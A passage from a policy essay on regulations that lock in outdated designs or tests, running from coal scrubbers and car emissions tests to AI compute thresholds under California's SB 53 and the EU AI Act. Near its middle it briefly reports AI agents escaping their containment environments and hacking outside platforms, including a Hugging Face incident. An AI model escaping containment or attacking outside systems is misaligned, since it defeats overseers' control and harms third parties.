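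Any freeze the scrubber rule caused lasted a few years at most. The rule kept plants from complying by burning low-sulphur coal alone, but that coal became a strong competitor only in the late 1980s, when railway deregulation made it much cheaper to ship, and Congress repealed the rule in 1990. The rule's other purpose, protecting miners, was still a concern at the time.

### What surveys of companies and countries add

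*The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets* (Blind, Petersen and Riillo, 2017) uses a German survey of companies to compare government regulation with formal standards, the technical specifications that committees of companies and other interested parties write in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. It measures innovation efficiency, which is roughly how much innovation a company gets for its effort.

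In markets with little uncertainty, regulation was associated with higher efficiency and formal standards with lower efficiency. In very uncertain markets, the pattern reversed. The proposed explanation is that officials may know less than companies about where an unsettled technology is heading, while established companies may bend the rules of a settled market in their own favour. The history of GSM fits this explanation, since engineers rather than officials wrote its specification.

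The study covers companies in one country and finds associations, which do not prove that the rules caused the difference. It also compares formal standards with regulation as a whole, without separating rules that name a device from rules that set a result. It therefore supports caution about early regulation but does not show which kind to avoid.

*Regulation and Innovation* (Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah, November 2025), a British review, reports that broad requirements encourage companies to develop new ways of complying, while narrow ones encourage them to find ways round the rule. Its companion review, *Standards and Innovation* (Abdul-Rahman and Ozusaglam, November 2025), describes a study of British manufacturers from 2006 to 2012, in which technology standards helped companies make small improvements but reduced their incentive to attempt radical ones. Letting companies choose how to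 comply does not guarantee radical innovation either. When the Netherlands tightened a compulsory performance standard for houses, builders also responded with incremental changes.

Both reviews warn that most studies cover mature industries and examine one type of rule at a time. The second also contradicts itself about the effect of standards in volatile markets, the point that matters most for new technologies. Its summary says standards may restrict efficiency in these markets, but its main text says they help, which matches what Blind and colleagues found.

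Comparisons between countries are also hard to interpret when they measure innovation by patents, because patent counts are a poor guide to whether a rule has improved a technology. Blind and Münch (2024), in *The interplay between innovation, standards and regulation in a globalising economy*, followed 26 high-income countries from 1998 to 2018 and found that deregulation went with more patents but not with more spending on research. They suspect that companies used patents to replace the protection against rivals that regulation had given them. Scrubber patents, by contrast, declined after 1990 while new scrubbers removed more sulphur.

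This research provides little evidence about when to regulate. *Impact of Industry Conditions on Innovation* notes that researchers often warn against setting standards too early or too late, but that no one had systematically studied how timing affects innovation. The claim that early rules are especially dangerous still rests mostly on individual cases.

### Why users stay with an old standard

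The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) how users can stay with an old standard even when everyone would be better off switching together. Suppose two companies use the same old system and a better one appears. Each benefits from using the same system as the other. The invented numbers below give the benefit to company A, then to company B.

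| | B stays | B moves |
|---|---|---|
| A stays | 5, 5 | 4, 1 |
| A moves | 1, 4 | 8, 8 |

Both would prefer to move together, which gives them 8 each instead of 5. But a company that moves alone gets only 1.

If each company knows the other's preferences, there is no trap. Company A can move first, because B will then choose between 4 and 8 and will follow. But A may be unsure how much B likes the new system. If A thinks B will follow with probability p, moving first is worth 8p + (1 − p) on average, which exceeds 5 only if p is more than 4/7, or about 57 percent. Waiting is even more attractive if A can follow later, since B might take the risk instead. When both companies reason this way, neither moves.

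A government can end such a standoff by setting a date for everyone to move together. The GSM operators did much the same by contract when they agreed to deploy the system. But if a law requires the old system, B cannot follow even if it wants to, so p is zero and only the legislature can move first. Farrell and Saloner's later work also describes the opposite danger, in which new users rush to a new system and strand the people who depend on the old one. This happened to American drivers whose emergency-call systems stopped working when the analogue phone network closed.

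Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, also economists, doubt that this trap is common. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) they examined the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survived although the rival Dvorak layout was much faster. They found that the main evidence for the Dvorak came from tests connected with its inventor, and that a more careful government test in 1956 showed no advantage in retraining typists. Abdul-Rahman and Ozusaglam cite QWERTY as a classic case of an industry locked into a poor choice, but do not mention this objection.

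Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the owner of a much better product has a reason to help customers switch, and can do so by offering discounts, renting out equipment or paying them. They also separate choices that look bad in hindsight from choices that people knew were worse at the time and could have avoided at reasonable cost. Only the second kind shows that a market has failed, and they consider proven examples rare.

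Utah's digital signature law supports Liebowitz and Margolis's view, since people ignored the certificates it favoured and nobody was stuck with them. The oxygen rule for American gasoline does not, because no discount could make oxygen-free fuel legal in the cities the rule covered. Liebowitz and Margolis could fairly reply that this rule was a political choice, since farmers benefited from ethanol, and had little to do with markets. Lock-in and frozen designs are therefore worth separating. Their objection is strong against claims about lock-in, but it depends on sellers being free to offer the better product, and a law can take that freedom away.

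### Why regulators name the device anyway

A rule can avoid the risks of naming a device by setting a result instead, but this is often difficult. In *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead argue that a performance standard works only if officials can define the result they want, measure it and check it at reasonable cost. An inspector can see in a minute whether a plant has a scrubber, but finding out how much sulphur it removes over a year takes instruments, records and some trust in the people who keep them. A company that knows exactly how officials will measure the result can also cheat, as Volkswagen did on exhaust tests.

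Small companies may also prefer a rule that tells them what to buy. A performance standard gives them more freedom, but they have to work out how to comply and prove that they have.

When officials can neither measure the result nor name one device that suits every company, they can require each company to analyse its own risks and write a plan to control them. Coglianese and Lazer describe this approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), and food-safety law works partly this way. Such a rule is unlikely to freeze a design, but officials then have to judge whether each plan is any good.

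In practice, the line between dictating equipment and limiting emissions is often blurred. Taylor and colleagues note that many American environmental statutes limit EPA's power to dictate equipment. Instead, EPA often picks a technology that already works and sets the limit at what it can achieve, as it did with car exhausts in the 1970s. In *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, Hart (2018) finds that rules of this kind can spread the best current equipment without encouraging anyone to improve on it. If every company faces the same cost, the industry can pass it on to customers instead of developing better equipment.

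Hart's remedy is a limit that companies expect to become stricter over time, but it still has to be achievable. California's 1990 requirement for zero-emission vehicles led to a decade of lobbying and lawsuits but few new vehicles, and the state had to scale it back. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) similarly favours ambitious goals with flexibility in how to meet them. Meyers and de Streel think prescriptive rules are most likely to lock in existing technology in digital markets, where the direction of change is uncertain and newcomers are often the innovators. Amazon and Microsoft supported their project, but so did several European regulators, and their conclusion is close to that of Blind and colleagues.

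### The cost of a frozen rule

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of what a frozen design costs:

cost = yearly loss from the excluded design × amendment lag in years

The yearly loss from an outdated rule should be net of whatever the rule still achieves. For example, a 1982 estimate found that shaping American headlamps to the car's body could save 22 million gallons of fuel a year. If the sealed-beam rule stopped fitting the technology when fuel prices jumped at the end of 1973, it was out of date for about nine and a half years before regulators changed it in June 1983. The total loss would then be 22 million × 9.5, or about 209 million gallons.

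That total is probably too high, because the new lamps would have reached the roads gradually as people replaced their cars. If the saving had grown steadily from zero to 22 million gallons, the total would be half as large. Even the higher figure is less than Americans burned in a single day, so although the design did freeze, drivers could easily afford the extra fuel.

The formula also shows that a long lag alone does not make a rule bad. Utah took about a decade to repeal its signature law, but the yearly loss was close to zero. The oxygen rule lasted less time after experts rejected it but did more harm, because it put more MTBE into drinking water. The formula leaves out inventions nobody pursued, such as better ways of cleaning coal, and these may be the largest loss when a technology is young.

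Four conditions make a mandate more likely to freeze a design. They come from a few cases, many of them well known because something went wrong, so they indicate risk but cannot be used to estimate a probability.

- The technology is immature. Legislators cannot compare a device with alternatives that do not exist yet. Utah and the regulators who approved the CBS colour television system both took this risk.
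- Nobody agrees on how to measure the outcome. Officials then regulate something they can check, such as a piece of equipment or a product's resemblance to an older one, as with American medical devices.
- The amendment lag is long, as it was for the GSM frequencies and, far worse, for metal-on-metal hips.
- Complying requires heavy investment. The companies that paid for it then have a reason to keep the rule, as do people whose jobs depend on it, such as the miners of high-sulphur coal.

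## Does a fixed compute threshold tie AI law to large training runs?

A compute threshold ties the law to large training runs much more tightly than it ties developers to them, because it decides which AI models carry legal duties, not how developers build them. Developers who learn to do more with less computation can therefore fall outside the law, and by the end of 2026 at least one leading company had partly done so. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it released that year used less computation than the threshold in California's law.

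### Why legislators chose training compute

Legislators wanted to identify, before release, the few models that might help someone kill many people or cause enormous damage. There was no agreed way to measure that danger, but for years the models trained with the most computation had also been the most capable, and a developer can easily add up the computation.

A training run's total compute can be calculated from four numbers: how many chips the developer uses, how many operations each can perform per second, what share of that speed the chips reach in practice, and how long training lasts. Suppose a company trains on 25,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, at 40 percent of full speed. Together they perform 10^19 operations per second, so 10^26 FLOP takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. The company therefore knows roughly what the total will be before training starts,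 but finds out what the model can do only afterwards.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that compute also has practical advantages over data and algorithms as a target for regulation. A large training run uses so much power and equipment that outsiders can detect it. Governments can block purchases of advanced chips, and anyone can express the total compute used as a number.

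The reliability of that number depends on the developer's honesty, however. Ansari points out that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. Some Nvidia chips already contain counters that record operations, but engineers built them for debugging, and a determined developer could probably interfere with them.

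### The thresholds in force and in draft

The American figure of 10^26 FLOP comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers to report training runs above it. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, no model on the market exceeded that threshold at the time, and the figure has no strong technical basis. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and Grok 3 became the first model to exceed the threshold in February, but state legislators still kept the figure.

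| Law or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Enacted in 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Enacted, and amended in March 2026 to follow California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Discussion draft in the US House of Representatives |
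| Anthropic's proposal | 10^25 | The company's recommendation since June 2026 |

European law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. But the developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

California's law has no such escape, but it requires less of most developers. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a company that meets only the compute threshold must publish a brief transparency report. Companies that also have $500 million or more in revenue must publish a fuller report on each model they release and a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law does not prescribe how companies manage these risks.

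To satisfy opponents, legislators limited the bill in September 2025 to models above the threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers it covered (California State Assembly, 2025). New York also narrowed its law. The RAISE Act originally covered models distilled from larger ones and included a $100 million training-cost test. Amendments in March 2026 removed both and adopted California's wording.

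*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends their general approach. It favours compulsory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good reason not to write methods into a statute, but it does not settle which companies should have to be transparent, which the states decided with a fixed compute threshold.

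### How quickly the threshold decays

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. If the amount they need halves every h years, a capability that took C₀ FLOP at the start takes this much after t years:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

If the computation needed for a given capability halves every year, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP takes 5 × 10^25 after one year and 1.25 × 10^25 after three. A developer could then build an equally capable model with an eighth of the computation, and a law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not apply to it.

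Recent progress has probably been faster. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, guessed that training methods new in 2026 made computation about three times as effective. If developers gained that much every year, the halving time would be 12 ÷ log₂3, or about 7.6 months.

| Years after the law sets 10^26 FLOP | Compute for the same capability, halving every year | Compute for the same capability, falling threefold every year |
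|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

At the faster rate, the compute needed for the same capability falls below both the European and American thresholds within three years. Nesov supposed that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. On that assumption, a developer using the newer methods could match it with about 10^26 FLOP, the point at which the American laws begin to apply.

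Nesov's threefold figure is one person's inference from the companies' published charts, and it covers a single year. Better evidence shows that something sped up, though it does not yield a halving time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses figures that OpenAI released for 13 of its models. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. On a fixed sample from OpenAI's own codebase, the loss fell about seven times faster from early 2026 than it had from 2022 through 2025.

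Some of that could have come from larger training runs, which the threshold would catch. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who thinks that more efficient use of compute accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, a halving time of a year is too long for 2026, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

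The drafters also could not test whether models became dangerous at 10^26 FLOP, because no model released by 2023 had used that much compute. Utah's legislators had the same problem when they wrote rules for digital certificates before anyone had bought one.

### The opposite error

A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. Ansari reports that the compute used to train the leading systems had doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows 64-fold in three years, so a threshold set at the frontier would soon be far below it. The research group Epoch AI projected roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The Center argues that many of these models will pose no catastrophic risk and that reporting on them will amount to a tax on their developers.

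This is less worrying than it looks. Under SB 53, a company with less than $500 million in revenue has to publish the short report and tell the state about serious incidents but does not need a risk framework, so most of those 200 models would probably put little burden on their developers. The projection may also be too high. Most leading developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders estimate it, and Anthropic has said that outsiders generally overestimated the compute behind Claude.

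A fixed threshold can still be too high and too low at once, because drafters may use it for two purposes. It becomes too high to catch every model that could do a certain amount of harm as training methods improve, and too low to single out the few newest and least understood models as budgets grow.

Erben and colleagues, whose defence of the European threshold Ansari summarises, recommended raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP to keep up with the growth in training runs. Anthropic recommends lowering the American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 to cover strong models that need only small runs. Changing a threshold can fix one of these problems only by making the other worse.

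### Capability without a large training run

Besides using better methods in the main training run, a developer can get a capable model without crossing the threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers. The small model picks up much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Other techniques shrink a finished model by storing its numbers less precisely or removing parts that contribute little.

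*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites four techniques, listed by Pistillo and Villalobos, that could produce frontier capabilities below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model by training it further on selected material, reuse components of existing models, or expand a trained model into a larger one instead of starting from scratch. It can also use far more computation than usual when the model answers questions, which involves no extra training.

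That last technique, heavy inference, is the hardest to cover with a training threshold. Suppose a model solves a difficult programming problem on 2 percent of its attempts, and a user can check each answer automatically. If the user runs 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. Models can also reason at greater length before answering, or work inside software that gives them tools and a memory. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more inference.

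Inference costs money each time, so a developer who uses it to replace some training produces a model that is dangerous mainly in the hands of people who can afford to run it heavily. But the law would give regulators no advance warning of that danger. Ansari found that the European act, the revoked American order and the British voluntary code attached no duty to inference.

The gains from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results, are a less clear case. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. It attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) also reports strong evidence of acceleration on three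 of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models like o3.

However, reinforcement learning also uses compute, and the European threshold applies to cumulative training compute, so a developer who does enough reinforcement learning will eventually cross it. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 is therefore strong evidence against judging a model by its pretraining compute alone, but weaker evidence against counting all of its training compute.

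### What California's threshold missed in 2026

The most direct evidence comes from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. On December 4, 2026, he said that most of the Claude models released that year, including models that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them much less, according to the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). The figure counts reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to backslashN. McCandlish attributed many of the recent gains to better algorithms and said that AI's growing role in algorithm research could speed up progress without much larger training runs.

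McCandlish had some incentive to publish these figures, because they make Anthropic look efficient and the company had sold shares to the public two weeks earlier. But the disclosure also helped Anthropic's competitors, and he used it to argue for a lower threshold that he expected to affect Anthropic more than most developers. He believed that Anthropic trained more efficiently than its rivals but acknowledged that he could not see their data. The statement is therefore good evidence about Anthropic, but it does not show that OpenAI or Google also trains most of its models below the threshold.

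Nesov noted that "most" in the statement is consistent with Anthropic's biggest systems exceeding 10^26 FLOP, and thought that they probably did. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53 and has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but the duties that attach to each model don't apply to its smaller ones.

According to McCandlish, relying on the compute threshold alone had left an incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, outside the law. OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of the environment meant to contain them and hacked the site. But *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports a different explanation from the state, which said the hack did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold".

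A reporting threshold can be based on the amount of harm or the size of the model. SB 53 is aimed at deaths and billion-dollar losses, so a break-in at a website might fall short of that whatever model carried it out. In that case, lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP would not have brought the hack within the law. The incident clearly shows a gap in SB 53, but it is uncertain whether the compute threshold caused that gap.

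On November 18, 2026, California's government responded with a report, prepared with outside experts, that proposes broader changes. The report followed dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report recommends wider incident reporting, mandatory baseline standards that the state would set for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and use, emergency shutdown powers, and a power to limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

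If legislators apply baseline standards to all developers, as the governor's office proposes, those standards will not depend on whether a model crossed 10^26 FLOP. A limit on AI research done by AI would not depend on that threshold either, since such research could make small training runs more productive. It is unclear whether any of this will become law. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January.

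### Do thresholds steer how developers build models?

The complaint about headlamps would apply more closely to a compute threshold if it changed which models developers choose to make, rather than just missing some models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that critics worry SB 53 creates a cliff, and that companies will keep models just below 10^26 FLOP or arrange their business to stay under $500 million in revenue.

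Many of the sulphur scrubbers removed exactly the 90 percent that American law required. If developers were avoiding the compute threshold, their models should similarly bunch just under 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's models do not fit that pattern well, because many used "considerably less", and the company has asked for a threshold that would cover more of them. That is one company's account, and the secrecy around training compute would hide bunching at other developers.

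Developers also have little reason to stay below the American threshold, since crossing it obliges them to publish documents and report serious incidents. The original New York bill was aimed at training runs costing $100 million or more, and a developer spending that much is unlikely to make its model worse to save the cost of a report. The European duties are heavier, so developers have more reason to avoid them. New York's decision to stop covering distilled models gives developers a small extra reason to distil, but they already do so because small models are cheaper to run.

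A threshold influences design far more when crossing it means losing a market. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the rules define a restricted chip by its performance. A manufacturer that wants to keep selling there has a strong incentive to design a chip that falls just short of the limit. SB 53 has not yet shaped any model in this way. Ansari adds that the export controls also assume officials can stop buyers from combining many weaker chips into a powerful system, but the controls themselves don't give officials that ability.

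Proposals to slow AI development would put a similarly hard limit on models. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is a useful research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it ignores reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic expects developers to respond by getting more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, or by using the waiting time to find better training methods.

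A limit like that could shape the technology, possibly for the worse. For compute, this implies that the consequence of crossing a threshold matters more than its level. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is harmless to model design if it only triggers reporting, but it could push developers hard towards distillation and inference if a law banned training above it.

### Rival ways of deciding who is covered

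Most defenders of compute thresholds now treat them as a first filter. According to Ansari, Pistillo and colleagues consider thresholds practical but think regulators also need capability evaluations and monitoring after release. Ansari largely agrees, arguing that thresholds are necessary to identify models worth examining but insufficient because they give regulators no control over what happens after training. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, approves of the clear, narrow scope that SB 53's two numbers create but argues that the definition of a frontier model could be better.

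Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore what users get out of a model after training. No model had crossed 10^26 FLOP at that point, so her argument was a prediction. The Claude figures support much of it. They do not show that compute is useless to regulators, and McCandlish himself said that it remains an important foundation of AI development. If Nesov is right about the largest Claude models, a threshold of 10^26 still identifies a company's strongest models.

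The obvious replacement for compute is capability. The European act already defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models and uses FLOP only to presume that a model has them. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and revise it regularly. A capability-based definition would deal with both distilled and efficient models, because it would not matter how a developer had produced them. But regulators would need trustworthy tests, and a developer would not know whether the law applied until the model existed.

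Pretraining loss is a possible compromise, because it is a single number that tracks ability better than compute does. The METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes called it "directionally much better than just compute". But it is easier to manipulate than compute. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so would look weaker than it was. Developers also measure loss on different texts, so their figures are hard to compare. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still think a limit based on loss would do some good alongside other measures.

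Another answer is to regulate companies instead of models, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Under their proposal, the law would apply to a business based on its size as an AI developer, measured for instance by its spending on AI research, and would cover how the business manages risk as a whole. One company may train dozens of models, use some only internally and combine others, so the boundaries of a single training run matter less than they did. Such a rule would have covered the whole Claude family, however little compute each model used.

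SB 53 already has a company-based element in its $500 million revenue test, but a developer must cross the compute threshold first. Removing the compute threshold would close the gap that McCandlish described but open others. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could train a dangerous model without meeting the revenue test, so spending is a better measure than revenue. Neither measure would cover someone who fine-tunes a published model at low cost. A company-based rule would also cover harmless work by large companies, although the burden is light if the law mainly requires a risk framework.

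Regulators could instead attach duties to how models are used. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act put obligations on model developers alone, while California's failed SB 1047 had also covered companies that supply computing power. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that major providers already had working technology for 15. But these methods worked only if the company running the model cooperated and its users were not very sophisticated. Checking what people ask a model also intrudes on their privacy far more than counting the operations in a training run.

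No single criterion is enough, though a compute threshold still has the advantage that developers know in advance whether a model will cross it. On this evidence, it would probably be best to use a company's spending to decide whether it must have a risk framework, and to treat a compute threshold as one of several reasons to look closely at a particular model. Compute would then serve the purpose its defenders now claim for it, and the law would still cover a large developer that found a way to train with less compute.

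### Is the compute threshold a frozen design?

A rule can freeze a design only if it excludes or penalises an alternative, and the compute threshold hardly does either. It prohibits no way of building a model and lightly penalises only large training runs. If it affects developers' choices at all, it pushes them towards efficient training, distillation and inference. The sealed-beam rule, by contrast, made the newer product illegal.

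The other two conditions, a viable alternative and a reason that no longer holds, help explain why people still see a resemblance. Viable alternatives to very large training runs exist, as Claude shows, but the law leaves developers free to use them. The reason for having some trigger is as strong as ever, but the reason for relying on compute alone has weakened. Only the statute's definition is outdated, much as a wattage limit on headlamps would have failed to cover the halogen bulb.

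A law that misses its target does a different kind of harm from one that freezes a product. Drivers used more fuel with the sealed beam because they could not buy a better lamp. A compute threshold that is too high leaves the public without information about models that regulators never hear of, and this gap grows each year as training becomes more efficient. The gap matters especially for SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law was meant to ease the dilemma of acting too early or too late by producing evidence for later laws. A threshold that leaves out capable models removes some of the most useful evidence.

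The threshold could become hard to change, even though no factory depends on it. New York and Illinois copied California's wording and the federal draft uses the same figure, so any correction has to pass several legislatures. Companies benefit from consistent rules, so they will have a reason to resist the first state that tries to change its threshold. SB 53 requires an annual reassessment, but the legislature has to act on it. Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53, and began asking for 10^25 in June 2026. If the compute needed for a given capability is falling threefold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about 25 months of progress.

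## What happens when a law prescribes the test?

Even if a law leaves a product's design open, a test written into it can go out of date as the product changes. This happened to Europe's laboratory test for cars, and manufacturers improved their test results much faster than their cars. AI tests can go out of date within months. The main laws on frontier models name no particular test, which avoids this problem but leaves companies largely free to choose how they examine themselves.

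### The European driving cycle

Until 2017, new European cars got their official fuel consumption figures from the New European Driving Cycle. In a laboratory, a driver ran the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes and 11 kilometres, with gentle acceleration and a brief stretch at 120 kilometres an hour. The pattern was fixed so that different laboratories would get the same result for the same car. Regulators last amended it in the 1990s.

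The test became much more important in 2009, when the European Union set mandatory limits on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, with penalties for exceeding them. A car emits carbon dioxide in proportion to the fuel it burns, so the same test measured both emissions and fuel consumption. Official emissions had been falling by about 1 percent a year and began to fall by about 3 percent a year. Manufacturers met the 2015 target two years early.

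Drivers saw much less improvement. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), compared official figures with the fuel that about 1.3 million cars in eight countries used on the road. Road emissions exceeded the official value by about 8 percent for cars new in 2001 and by 39 percent for cars new in 2017. The yearly figures below come from one of the study's 15 sources, a German website where drivers log their fuel use, which gives a slightly smaller gap.

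| Year | Official emissions (g/km) | Estimated road emissions (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2002 | 167 | 181 | 8% |
| 2003 | 166 | 181 | 9% |
| 2004 | 164 | 180 | 10% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2006 | 162 | 181 | 12% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2008 | 154 | 178 | 16% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2010 | 140 | 169 | 21% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2012 | 132 | 167 | 27% |
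| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2014 | 123 | 165 | 34% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2016 | 118 | 163 | 38% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

The exact size of the gap is uncertain. An earlier edition of ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2017) put the 2016 gap at 42 percent. But the gap widened in all 15 sources, so self-selected drivers on one website cannot explain the increase.

Most of the growth in the gap came from manufacturers learning how to do well on the test. To simulate a road on rollers, a laboratory needs a figure for air and tyre resistance. Manufacturers supplied that figure, and independent testers who measured it themselves got higher values. The procedure also allowed tolerances that manufacturers could use in their favour. The gap jumped whenever a manufacturer redesigned a model, which suggests that engineers tuned each new generation to the test cycle.

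Some of the gap came from real changes in cars. Laboratories ran the test with the air conditioning off, although nearly every new car had it. Hybrid engines and systems that switch off the engine when the car stops did better in the laboratory than on the road. The test did not ban any design, but it gave carmakers a somewhat exaggerated reason to fit those technologies.

The average new car in 2017 officially used 5.1 litres per 100 kilometres. A gap of 39 percent adds about 2 litres, so a driver covering 15,000 kilometres a year would use an extra 300 litres, which costs nearly €400 at €1.30 a litre. Manufacturers that reported realistic figures also suffered, because their rivals could meet the limits more cheaply.

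The old test still did some good. In the table, road emissions fell by 1 percent from 2001 to 2007, before the limits, and by about 9 percent over the next ten years. Fuel prices and the recession may explain part of the later drop, but a flawed test with penalties was probably better than the voluntary targets it replaced.

### Volkswagen's software and the new tests

In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test. The software tracked steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The test is run on rollers, where the wheels turn but nobody steers. When the readings matched a test, the engine ran with its full controls on nitrogen oxides. On the road, the software relaxed them, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide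 had such software.

Engineers at West Virginia University had exposed the problem in 2014 by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, though the same model had passed in the laboratory. The fraud concerned nitrogen oxides, so it does not explain the carbon dioxide gap. Manufacturers produced most of that gap by exploiting the permitted test procedure.

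In September 2017, Europe began replacing the old cycle with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure, a laboratory test that lasts 30 minutes, covers about 23 kilometres and reaches 131 kilometres an hour. The new test applied to new models immediately and to all new cars a year later. Regulators also phased in tests of nitrogen oxides on real roads, where the route and traffic vary and software has no fixed pattern to recognise.

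The amendment lag was a little over eight years, counted from the 2009 limits, when the gap was already 18 percent and the official figure began to decide penalties. A stricter count starts in March 2014, when a United Nations working group adopted the new procedure, and gives about three and a half years in which regulators had a finished alternative but did not use it. For that period the old test meets the conditions for a frozen design, except that the law froze the measurement rather than the car.

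The new test is better but has started to drift too. Since 2021, new cars have carried meters that record fuel use. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, analysed readings from about 8 million of these cars. For petrol and diesel cars, including ordinary hybrids, road emissions exceeded the official values by 18 percent in 2021 and 19 percent in 2023. For plug-in hybrids, which drivers can charge from the mains, road emissions in 2023 were about five times the official value, mainly because the test assumes that people drive on electricity far more than they do. An outdated assumption in a test can do as much harm as an outdated driving cycle. Regulators plan to adjust this assumption in 2027, and the meters now let them measure the resulting error directly.

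### What AI laws ask developers to test

The AI laws that cover frontier models have so far avoided the European mistake. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Developers must also attack their own models to find weaknesses, a practice called adversarial testing, and document the results. The act does not name a test or a pass mark.

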